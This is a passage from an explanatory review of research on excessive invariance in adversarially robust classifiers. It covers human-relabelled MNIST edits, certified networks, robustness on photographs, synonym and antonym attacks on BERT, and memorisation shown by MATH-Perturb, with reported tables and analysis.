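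The table doesn't fully fit their summary that more robust models agree with people less often. Binary-ABS has the highest robust accuracy of the six classifiers under ℓ0 attacks on up to 25 pixels, at 63%, compared with 40% for the ℓ2-trained network. Yet it also agreed with people more often on the ℓ0 edits, 47% of the time compared with 27%. The ℓ∞-trained network has no measurable robustness to those ℓ0 attacks, but its agreement was still 24 points below the ordinary network's. The classifiers differ in design as well as in robustness, so the table can't isolate the effect of robustness.

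### Changing only the training radius

In an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of robustness training, Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks of a single design with ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the networks agreed with people less often on the ℓ∞ edits. Even networks trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. They found the same trend on the ℓ0 edits when they trained networks against changes measured by the sum of the absolute pixel differences, a stand-in for the ℓ0 norm that is easier to train with.

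The usual robust accuracy of the ℓ∞ networks, measured against the original labels, behaved quite differently:

| Training radius | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Beyond the training radius, robust training still causes excessive invariance but provides little robustness. The network trained at a radius of 0.2 has almost no resistance to attacks of size 0.3, yet it misses label-changing edits of size 0.3 and above more often than an undefended network does.

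The theory of misaligned distances does not predict this harm at small radii, where a network can be robust without giving a wrong answer. Training still made the networks less responsive, perhaps because a network that learns to ignore faint grey marks within a radius of 0.1 also gives less weight to somewhat stronger ones.

### A certified network that disagrees with people

The most striking result concerns a network with provable robustness, trained using a method called CROWN-IBP. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. (This group is not the one that developed TRADES.) CROWN-IBP computes bounds on each layer's outputs, then works backwards from the final layer to calculate a tighter bound on the minimum margin between the correct label's score and each of the others. Training increases these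 guaranteed margins directly.

Zhang and colleagues report a verified error, the share of test images for which the method can't prove that every image within the radius ε gets the original test label. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, the verified error was between 12.1% and 12.7%, depending on the training settings, so the certified robust accuracy was at least 87%. The error on unmodified images was between 1.8% and 2.8%.

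Tramèr and colleagues ran the trained network on all their ℓ∞ edits of size 0.4, including the ones that had failed to change people's minds:

| Measure | 100 automated edits | 50 handmade edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed people's label | 37% | 88% |
| Network's agreement with people | 63% | 12% |

On the automated edits, the network gave the original MNIST label 96% of the time, so by the usual measure it did even better than its guarantee. It agreed with people much less often (60% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 63% according to the detailed results). On the handmade edits, it agreed with people about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

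In both columns, the two percentages add up to 100, so a program that was given the original label and always repeated it would have agreed with people as often as this network did. For the certified images, the proof already guaranteed the network's answers, so only people's judgements were unknown.

This makes it possible to put a limit on the network's robustness as people would judge it. Let c be the share of test images that are correctly classified and certified, and m the share that someone can turn into another digit within the radius. At least c + m − 1 of the images belong to both groups. On each of those, the network must give a wrong answer to the edited digit, so

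$$\text{robust accuracy by people's labels}\;\le\;1-(c+m-1)\;=\;2-c-m.$$

If the handmade edits are typical of the test set, the limit is 2 − 0.87 − 0.88 = 25% at ε = 0.4 and 81% at ε = 0.3, where the best CROWN-IBP network has a verified error of 7% and handmade edits succeeded on 26% of images. A better certificate can therefore be a disadvantage, because with m fixed, each extra percentage point of certified accuracy lowers the limit by one point.

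Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. It guarantees that the classifier gives every image in the ball the original image's label. But users want each image labelled correctly, and at this radius a classifier can't meet both requirements for most test images.

### A radius that looks safe

Choosing the radius from the data would not have avoided this problem on MNIST. Half of the class separation that Yang and colleagues measured is about 0.37, so a radius of 0.3 is safe by that standard.

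If the classes really are as far apart as the measured images, the paper's perfect classifier, which picks the label of the nearest class, would keep the original label under every change of size 0.3. Its standard accuracy and robust accuracy would both be 100% by the dataset's labels. But it would be wrong about every 0.3 edit that changed people's answer, so its agreement with people on those edits would be 0%, the same as the adversarially trained network's.

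Class separation can't reveal this because it only compares images in the dataset with each other. Adding a few pale grey strokes to a digit may make most people see a different digit, even though the altered image is still far from any real MNIST image of the new digit.

### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison between the ordinary and adversarially trained networks at ε = 0.3 used 21 edited images. The ordinary network got seven of them right and the adversarially trained one got none. If neither network were better, all seven differences would favour the same network only about once in 64 tries, so the gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The ordinary network also got two-thirds of the images wrong, so robust training made an existing weakness worse, at least on images of this kind.

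The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that their undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the successful ℓ0 edits and none of the ℓ∞ edits, compared with 80% and 33% in the later paper. The ℓ0 results for the robust classifiers are the same in both versions. Compared with the 2019 undefended network, ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network agree with people slightly more often on the ℓ0 edits, and robust training no longer appears to do any harm on the ℓ∞ edits. So the claim that every robust classifier does worse than an undefended one is less certain than the table suggests.

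The human labels are also somewhat noisy. Forty people each labelled 50 edited images, giving 2,000 labels for at least 350 images. If the labels were spread evenly, each image received fewer than six, so one person's answer could decide whether it met the 70% threshold.

The radius sweep is better evidence that robust training does harm, because it keeps the network's design fixed. The certified result depends only on the proof and a reasonable number of edits that people read as new digits, so it needs no comparison with an ordinary network. People read 44 of the 50 handmade edits as new digits. But both results come from one very simple dataset, in which grey strokes are unusual.

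### Later tests with people

No other group seems to have repeated the full experiment with new edits and new networks. The closest is a partial replication by Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network of the design used by Mądry and colleagues and tested it on 100 of the published handmade edits. Its labels matched human judgement on 80.0% of them after ordinary training and on 57.9% after adversarial training at ε = 0.3. Standard accuracy fell much less, from 99.9% to 96.2%.

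This supports the claim that adversarial training itself causes the drop, since the two networks have the same design. But the test images and their human labels come from the original study, so anything unusual about those edits would affect both results. Rauter and colleagues also asked ten people to relabel 500 automated edits and concluded that the algorithm often assigns the wrong label. That fits the success rates in the original study, where many automated edits didn't look like their intended digit.

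*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) tested nine digit classifiers on images made by adjusting random noise until one classifier confidently labelled it, say, a 7 and another confidently labelled it a 3. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST digits. ABS predicted people's ratings best. The ℓ2-trained network also predicted them better than the ordinary networks did, although a network of the same kind had the lowest agreement on the ℓ0 edits. None of the nine classifiers predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

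The two findings are compatible because the images test different faults. Ordinary networks often assign digit labels to patterns that mean nothing to people, and ℓ2 training appears to reduce this. The edits by Tramèr and colleagues stay close to a real digit and test whether a network responds to a meaningful change. Robust training can therefore bring a network closer to human judgement on meaningless patterns but move it further away on edited digits.

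The newest test of this kind goes beyond digits. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because each choice matches exactly one classifier in the pair. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

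Reznik and colleagues conclude that robustness and agreement with people need separate tests. But their experiment can't show whether a robustness requirement caused the disagreements, because their pictures are not edits of an original photograph, so no perturbation radius applies to them.

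## Does the failure appear in photographs and text?

The evidence is more mixed for photographs and text than for handwritten digits. A change that is small as measured by a norm can replace the main object in a photograph, but photograph classifiers are not yet robust enough to make excessive invariance unavoidable. In text, one kind of robustness training made models miss changes of meaning. Language models also miss such changes because they reuse solutions they have learned, which is unrelated to robustness.

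### Changes that alter a photograph

Tramèr and colleagues use an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch to illustrate the problem. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size is invisible. In a second example, replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changes the image by a distance of 22.

The two changes have the same length because the ℓ2 norm does not depend on where in the picture a change falls. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, which makes 150,528 values. Noise of length 19 moves each value by about 0.05. A change of the same length could instead move about 4,000 values in one patch by 0.3 each, which is less than 3% of the picture. A robustness requirement therefore covers both the noise and the pineapple if its radius is at least 19, and neither otherwise. Tramèr and colleagues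 expect this in any dataset with small objects.

Researchers usually require much less robustness than that. The ℓ∞ examples below come from earlier studies that Tramèr and colleagues cite:

| Dataset and norm | Usual radius | Changes that altered what people see |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 25/255 reliably misled people; 32/255 can turn one class into another |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 16/255 gave a cat the look of a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class |
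| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 3 | 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple |

In every row the change is at least three times the usual radius. However, by 2020 at least two groups had tried to train CIFAR-10 networks that resist changes of 32/255. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that such networks are already too invariant, but did not test them.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered ImageNet photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. When an ordinary network guided the alterations, people's answers hardly changed. With a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, alterations of ℓ2 size 30 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers chose the new category in advance, people picked it about 60% of the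 time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

Requiring robustness within an ℓ2 radius of 30 would therefore force a network to give wrong answers around most of these photographs. This does not show that the robust networks are excessively invariant, because their answers changed too. The changes had to be roughly twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as the networks'.

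The experiment provides a way to make label-changing edits automatically. Tramèr and colleagues had found this hard for photographs because their method for digits compares images pixel by pixel, and they had suggested using a slightly robust network to generate the edits. Even with such edits, repeating the digit experiment would require photograph classifiers that resist changes as large as these edits, and no one could train them in 2020.

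### How often the usual radius is too large

The most detailed evidence at the usual CIFAR-10 radius comes from the study that produced the most robust network on the leaderboard. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained many networks with TRADES and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For a network with N weights and D training images of perfect quality, the formula is

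$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains. A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

The top network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. At that size, the formulas give a loss of 0.64 and a robust accuracy of about 78% if the generated images were as good as real ones. Ten times as many weights and images would raise robust accuracy to about 83%. With no limit on either, the loss would fall to 0.48 and robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. If the images were only as good as those from one of the study's best generators, the limit would be about 84%.

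Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance this way would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That would take 25,000 fast processors from 2024 about 3,000 years.

The limit applies to one family of networks and one way of training them. It is also a long extrapolation, since no network in the study had a robust accuracy above about 75%. A better training method could have a higher limit, so the formula alone doesn't show that the last 10% of images are impossible to classify robustly.

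Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked images and later the unaltered ones, and said how confident they were. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, also labelled the attacked images.

The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If they had labelled all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, which is close to the limit from the formula. This may be partly luck, because nobody checked whether people could read those 7,371 images.

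The study counts an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In about 284 of these (39%), most raters made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a picture of something else. The rest showed nothing clear.

| Outcome of the attack (2024) | Images out of 10,000 |
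|---|---|
| Network keeps the original label | 7,371 |
| Network changes its answer, original label still fits | 1,902 |
| Network changes its answer, picture shows nothing clear | about 443 |
| Network changes its answer, most people see the same new object | about 284 |

The network changed its answer on the 284 images in the last row, so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples. Most of the people agreed with the new answer, but the leaderboard counts the change as an error. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%.

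These images show that a radius of 8/255 is too large for at least 2.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, because a change within that radius can alter what most of the raters saw. A network with a robust accuracy above about 97% would therefore have to give the original label to some images that people see differently. Today's best network is far below that level, so the robustness requirement doesn't yet force it to ignore meaningful changes.

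The network may still ignore some changes that alter people's answers. Any such invariance-based examples would be around the other 7,371 images, where nobody looked for them. The attacks searched only for changes that alter the network's answer. The true share of images with a label-changing perturbation could therefore be higher than 2.8%. It could also be lower, because the raters were few, belonged to the research team and had misread some of the pictures before the attack.

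Adversarial training can create the same conflict. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which the ten-step attack used in training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Training still rewards the network for classifying the image as a horse, which teaches it to discount the features of a dog. The researchers give only this example and do not estimate how many training images the attack alters in this way.

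### Regions where the answer stays the same

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested more directly whether robust networks respond less to large changes. Their search moves a photograph towards a target of another class without lowering the network's confidence in the original class. They ran it on ordinary networks and on networks adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

For each source photograph, such as a goose, they took two of the final images, which might look like a terrier and a meerkat. They then blended the three pictures in 66 different proportions and averaged the network's confidence in "goose" over the blends:

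| Network (2023) | Confidence on the source photograph | Mean confidence over the blends | Blends relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.56 | 57% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.83 | 94% |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.68 | 80% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.59 | 78% |

The robust ResNet-50's confidence stayed nearly as high across the blends, including mixtures of the two final images with little or no visible goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training worsens under-sensitivity at distances far beyond the radius used in training. The table supports this for ResNet-50. For DeiT-S, robust training lowered confidence over the blends, mostly because it lowered confidence in general.

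The final images also differed more from their targets when the network was robust. The mean largest pixel difference rose from 0.046 to 0.746 for ResNet-50 and from 0.116 to 0.821 for DeiT-S. Traces of the source photograph were visible in the images found for the robust DeiT-S. The robust networks were therefore harder to fool with a picture that looks exactly like a terrier, even though ResNet-50 had a larger region of unchanged answers.

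A simple linear model shows how reducing sensitivity in one direction can leave too little in another. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a matrix that stretches the most sensitive direction by 100 and the least sensitive by 1. A change of 0.01 in the most sensitive direction then moves the output by 1. Dividing the matrix by 100 removes that sensitivity, but it also reduces the smallest stretch to 0.01, so the input must change by 100 in that direction to move the output by 1. Training could avoid the problem by making the stretches more equal. The results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S suggest that the outcome depends on the network.

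Most of the blends have no agreed true label, so constant confidence on them isn't clearly an error. With only two pairs of networks, the experiment also can't separate the effect of robust training from other differences in how each network was made.

### Robust training can improve a network's features

Several experiments point the other way. They examine a network's features, the numbers that it computes in its inner layers before it chooses a label. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used the last layer before the scores. Let R(x) be the list of features in that layer for an image x. They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂ and searched for

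$$\min_\delta\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2,$$

which is the change δ that brings the features of the source closest to those of the target.

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the source, although its features nearly matched the target's. With a ResNet-50 adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm, the result looked like the target, even when the search started from random noise or the target came from a class the network had never seen. When the researchers limited the size of δ, they could not closely match the target's features in the robust network until the limit was much larger than the training radius.

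Part of the reason is that robust training limits how fast the features can change. If moving the image by a distance of 1 can move the features by at most K, then giving the source exactly the target's features requires

$$\|\delta\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|R(x_1)-R(x_2)\|_2}{K}.$$

Suppose the two images' features are 10 apart. If K is 1,000, a change of length 0.01 may be enough to match them. If K is 1, the change must have a length of at least 10, so it is more likely to be visible. In an ordinary network, many image pairs share features because an invisible change can move the features a long way. These pairs result partly from excessive sensitivity, so it makes sense that training against sensitivity-based attacks removes them.

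Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test with people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image does. They made each metamer by adjusting noise until the activity matched. About 20 people per experiment then sorted the metamers and natural images into 16 categories.

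People's accuracy on metamers of the last layers of ordinary networks was close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Metamers of adversarially trained networks were more recognisable in every case, though never as recognisable as the natural images. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. Adversarial training usually made metamers more recognisable in networks that recognise spoken words too.

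More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers, however. Across 26 networks for images, the correlation between the two was 0.73, but it came mainly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust, modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. The one designed to lose less information when it shrinks an image had much more recognisable metamers. A robustness score is therefore a poor measure of whether a network and a person ignore the same things.

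In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues found a similar improvement when they adjusted noise images until a network gave one label with over 90% confidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the adjusted images varied in fewer dimensions as robust accuracy rose, from about 3,060 for an ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, still far more than for photographs. A few of the images for the best networks looked like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

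The fixed 90% confidence threshold probably exaggerates the improvement. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident in photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. The threshold therefore excludes many images that a robust network would still label "horse", including real horses. The recognisable pictures are better evidence because they show what the network responds to most strongly, but they appeared only for the classes with the fewest dimensions.

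### Better features with answers that are too constant

These results do not contradict the digit experiments, because a network can notice a change in its features and still give the same answer. Suppose a network has two features that people would find sensible. One describes the object and equals 0 for a goldfinch and 1 for a pineapple, and the other describes the surroundings in the same way. The network adds them and answers "pineapple" if the sum is above 1.5:

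| Image | Object | Surroundings | Sum | Network's answer | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a goldfinch | 0 | 0 | 0 | goldfinch | goldfinch |
| Same photograph with the bird replaced | 1 | 0 | 1 | goldfinch | pineapple |
| Ordinary photograph of a pineapple | 1 | 1 | 2 | pineapple | pineapple |

All three images have different features, so the network would pass Engstrom and colleagues' test on them. It labels both ordinary photographs correctly. It also keeps its answer when someone replaces the bird, as robustness within an ℓ2 radius of 19 requires. Tramèr and colleagues argue more generally that robustness at too large a radius forces the final answer to be too constant but implies nothing about the features.

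The radius also matters. Engstrom and colleagues trained at small radii, where a change rarely alters what people see, so requiring the network to keep its answer mostly agrees with human judgement. The certified digit classifier kept its answer within a radius at which handmade edits nearly always changed people's answers. Training at small radii also did some harm in the digit experiments. Nobody has run the corresponding test on photographs, which would need edited images that people have relabelled and networks that differ only in their training radius.

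### Synonyms and antonyms

The test is easier in text, because a program can reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing a single word. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) used such replacements in *Balanced Adversarial Training* to look for the same trade-off in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that researchers adapt to classification tasks. They call sensitivity-based examples "fickle" and invariance-based ones "obstinate".

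In one of the tasks, MNLI, the model is given two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence says that employers are still driving, and the second that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. BERT correctly answered that the second follows. When the attack changed "continued" to "incessant", a supposed synonym, and made a small change to the first sentence, BERT's answer changed. When it changed "employers" to "employee" in the second sentence, BERT still answered that it follows, with 99.5% confidence.

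The synonym attack can replace any number of words and succeeds if the model's answer changes. The antonym attack succeeds if the answer stays the same after a single word is replaced. Chen and colleagues left out sentence pairs if swapping in an antonym was unlikely to change the label. They ran the same tests on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. For each pair, the model decides whether the two questions mean the same thing.

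They compared ordinary training with two existing methods for resisting synonym attacks. A2T is a form of adversarial training. SAFER, which can also provide certificates, randomly replaces words with nearby ones throughout training. The results for BERT in 2022 were as follows, with a lower success rate being better for the model:

| Training method | MNLI accuracy | MNLI synonym attack | MNLI antonym attack | QQP synonym attack | QQP antonym attack |
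|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced Adversarial Training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

On MNLI, SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by 26 percentage points but raised that of antonym attacks by 6. With RoBERTa, the antonym rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered sentences barely changed, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the trade-off.

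A2T made both the synonym and antonym attacks less successful with BERT, and with RoBERTa it raised the antonym attack's success rate by only one or two points. Chen and colleagues describe the trade-off as a risk of standard adversarial training, but in their results it appears mainly with SAFER. SAFER also resisted synonym attacks much better than A2T did, so the harm may appear only when a model becomes very stable.

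Most of the failures existed before any robustness training. The ordinary BERT model missed a reversed word in 57.5% of the MNLI cases, and SAFER raised that rate by about a tenth. In another test, the attack added or removed a negation, such as by changing "can" to "can't". Training with SAFER made models miss more of these changes on QQP but had no significant effect on MNLI.

The choice of synonyms may explain part of the trade-off. The researchers picked replacements by the similarity of word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts words appear in. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors. If some of SAFER's replacements reversed the meaning of a sentence, its training directly taught the model to ignore such reversals, just as training with too large a radius teaches an image classifier to ignore meaningful changes.

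Nobody checked the true label of every altered sentence. Chen and colleagues point out that changing "the weather is great" to "the weather is bad" may not change the true label if the rest of the sentence still recommends going outside. So some of the successful antonym attacks are probably not errors by the model. This affects the comparison between training methods less, because all were tested with the same procedure.

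Their remedy uses both kinds of change in training. For each sentence x, it makes one version with synonyms, x_s, and one with antonyms, x_a. It then adds a term to the ordinary loss:

$$\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big).$$

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two sentences, and m is a chosen margin. The term is zero only if the antonym version is at least m farther from the original than the synonym version is. With m = 1, distances of 0.2 to the synonym version and 0.3 to the antonym version give a penalty of 0.9. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the synonym version closer or the antonym version farther away.

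On MNLI, this cut BERT's antonym failures from 57.5% to 34.3% and its synonym failures from 36.6% to 25.7%, without lowering accuracy. Synonym failures were still much more common than with SAFER. The training and test changes came from the same kind of word lists, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of changes in meaning.

### Maths questions with new answers

A language model can also fail to adjust its answer when a question changes because it has memorised how to solve the original. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 279 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each question, changing as little of the text as possible but giving each version a different answer from the original. The original method still works for the simple version but not for the hard one.

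One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, were sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a fixed order, and the first and third must each have been sitting next to the second. The second presenter must therefore have sat in the middle, which is true of a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, sometimes treated the new condition as "all three sat together" and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts, and this confusion accounted for 30% of its mistakes.

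Huang and colleagues published these scores in February 2025. The models could not run code:

| Model | Original questions | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

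The strongest models did as well or nearly as well on the simple versions as on the originals. The simple versions have new answers, so the models were not repeating memorised ones. The drop on the hard versions is more difficult to interpret. Those questions also require harder mathematics, so a model can notice the change and still fail to solve the new problem.

Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models to separate the causes. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, though these are rough estimates given the small samples. In the memorisation cases, the model assumed that an original condition still held, applied the original method without checking whether it fitted, or gave the original answer. Showing a model the original question and its solution first could worsen its performance, because it sometimes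 missed the difference between the questions and copied the method.

Memorisation is clearer in MetaMath-13B, a weaker model from 2023. Some of the original questions came from the part of MATH that developers use for training, and the rest from its test set. The model answered 32.3% of the original training questions correctly but only 5.2% of the original test questions. On the simple versions, which change the details, it lost this advantage, scoring 7.3% on those based on training questions and 7.8% on those based on test questions.

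*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) summarizes many studies as showing that language models match patterns and do not truly reason. The MATH-Perturb scores support only a narrower claim, that models sometimes apply a familiar method where it no longer works. All 18 models tested date from early 2025 or before. The leading models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics, so the scores can't be used to estimate how often a current model makes this mistake.

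The cause also differs from the one in the synonym experiment. SAFER trained BERT to keep its answer when words changed, which increased the antonym failures. Huang and colleagues did not add a robustness requirement to any model, and they attribute the errors to methods learned from earlier problems. A less strict robustness requirement might have helped BERT change its answer when a word was replaced with its opposite, but it would not stop a model from applying a memorised method to a changed question.

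## Does adding further requirements repair the damage?

When a requirement leaves out part of what people want from a network, researchers can add the missing part. They have added resistance to other kinds of change, invariance to rotations and shifts, and correct answers on edited images of digits. Some of these additions help, but others conflict with existing requirements. The most useful ones depend on knowing the true label, which is hard to obtain.

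### Resisting two kinds of change at once

Networks trained against one kind of perturbation often have little protection against others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one network can resist several kinds. They reused the task with one strong feature and many weak ones, and added perturbations measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all features.

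In the earlier example with 900 weak features, an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.2 can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, but shifting 900 weak features by 0.2 each would take a radius of 180. The two attacks therefore defeat different classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack (0.2) | Accuracy under ℓ1 attack (2) | Mean of the two |
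|---|---|---|---|
| Average of weak features | 0.13% | 99.83% | 49.98% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have a mean accuracy above 50% against the two attacks. The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weak features of inputs labelled +1 so that they centre on −0.1, while the strong feature is still +1 in 95% of cases. The ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of inputs labelled −1 so that it is +1 in 95% of cases, while the weak features still centre on −0.1. The two groups then look exactly alike but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

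This argument works even if the strong feature always matches the label, in which case accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness no longer conflict. But if the strong feature determines the label, reversing it arguably changes the true label, and the ℓ1 requirement would then be wrong.

They proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, a shift can move the strong feature to one of N positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores those positions resists the shift but has to use the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse. The mean error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term proportional to 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

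For real images, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network on whichever attack was worse for each image. With no conflict, that network could at best match the weaker of two specialised networks, each tested against its own attack. They also tried mixed attacks, which might combine half of the allowed rotation with half of the allowed pixel change:

| Dataset and attacks | Best possible without a conflict | One network, worse of the two attacks | Same network, mixed attacks |
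|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Combining two requirements lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points. The mixed attacks on MNIST lowered it by another 21 points, so a network can meet two requirements separately and still fail when both changes occur together.

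The worst result came on MNIST, where a network trained to be robust in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms together reached only about 50% accuracy under attack. This was partly because training used attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. The network learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold, which made the loss flat around each image and left these attacks with no gradient to follow. The network therefore appeared robust during training, but attacks that need no gradient fooled it.

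The losses on photographs don't prove that the requirements are incompatible there. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained against two attacks fitted their training images perfectly, so some of the loss may again come from too little data.

### When ignoring rotations and shifts costs robustness

Users usually want a classifier to give the same answer when an object is tilted or moved. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks can do this and also resist pixel changes. They used random rotations instead of worst-case ones because ordinary training often includes random rotations.

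They proved a trade-off on a variant of the task with strong and weak features. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p, and a classifier has accuracy s on rotated inputs, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;1-\frac{1-p}{p}\,s.$$

This is a weak limit when the strong feature is reliable. With p = 0.95 and s = 99%, it still allows an accuracy of 94.8% under attack. The better evidence comes from their experiments. On CIFAR-10, they trained the same network design in several ways and measured its accuracy on unaltered images, under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 and after random rotations of up to 180 degrees either way:

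| Training | Standard accuracy | Under attack | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| With rotated images | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, on rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Adversarial first, then rotated images | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotated images first, then adversarial | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Rotated images first, then gradual training on both | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

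Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by more than 25 points. Training for one property and then the other didn't help, because the network lost what it had learned first. The method in the last row gradually increases both the range of rotations and the perturbation radius. It beats adversarial training on rotated images in all three columns but is still well below the best specialised network in each.

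The added requirement can also be wrong. Kamath and colleagues also trained some networks on MNIST to ignore rotations of up to 180 degrees, although a 6 turned upside down is a 9. A digit classifier that ignores every rotation is excessively invariant, however robust it is to pixel changes.

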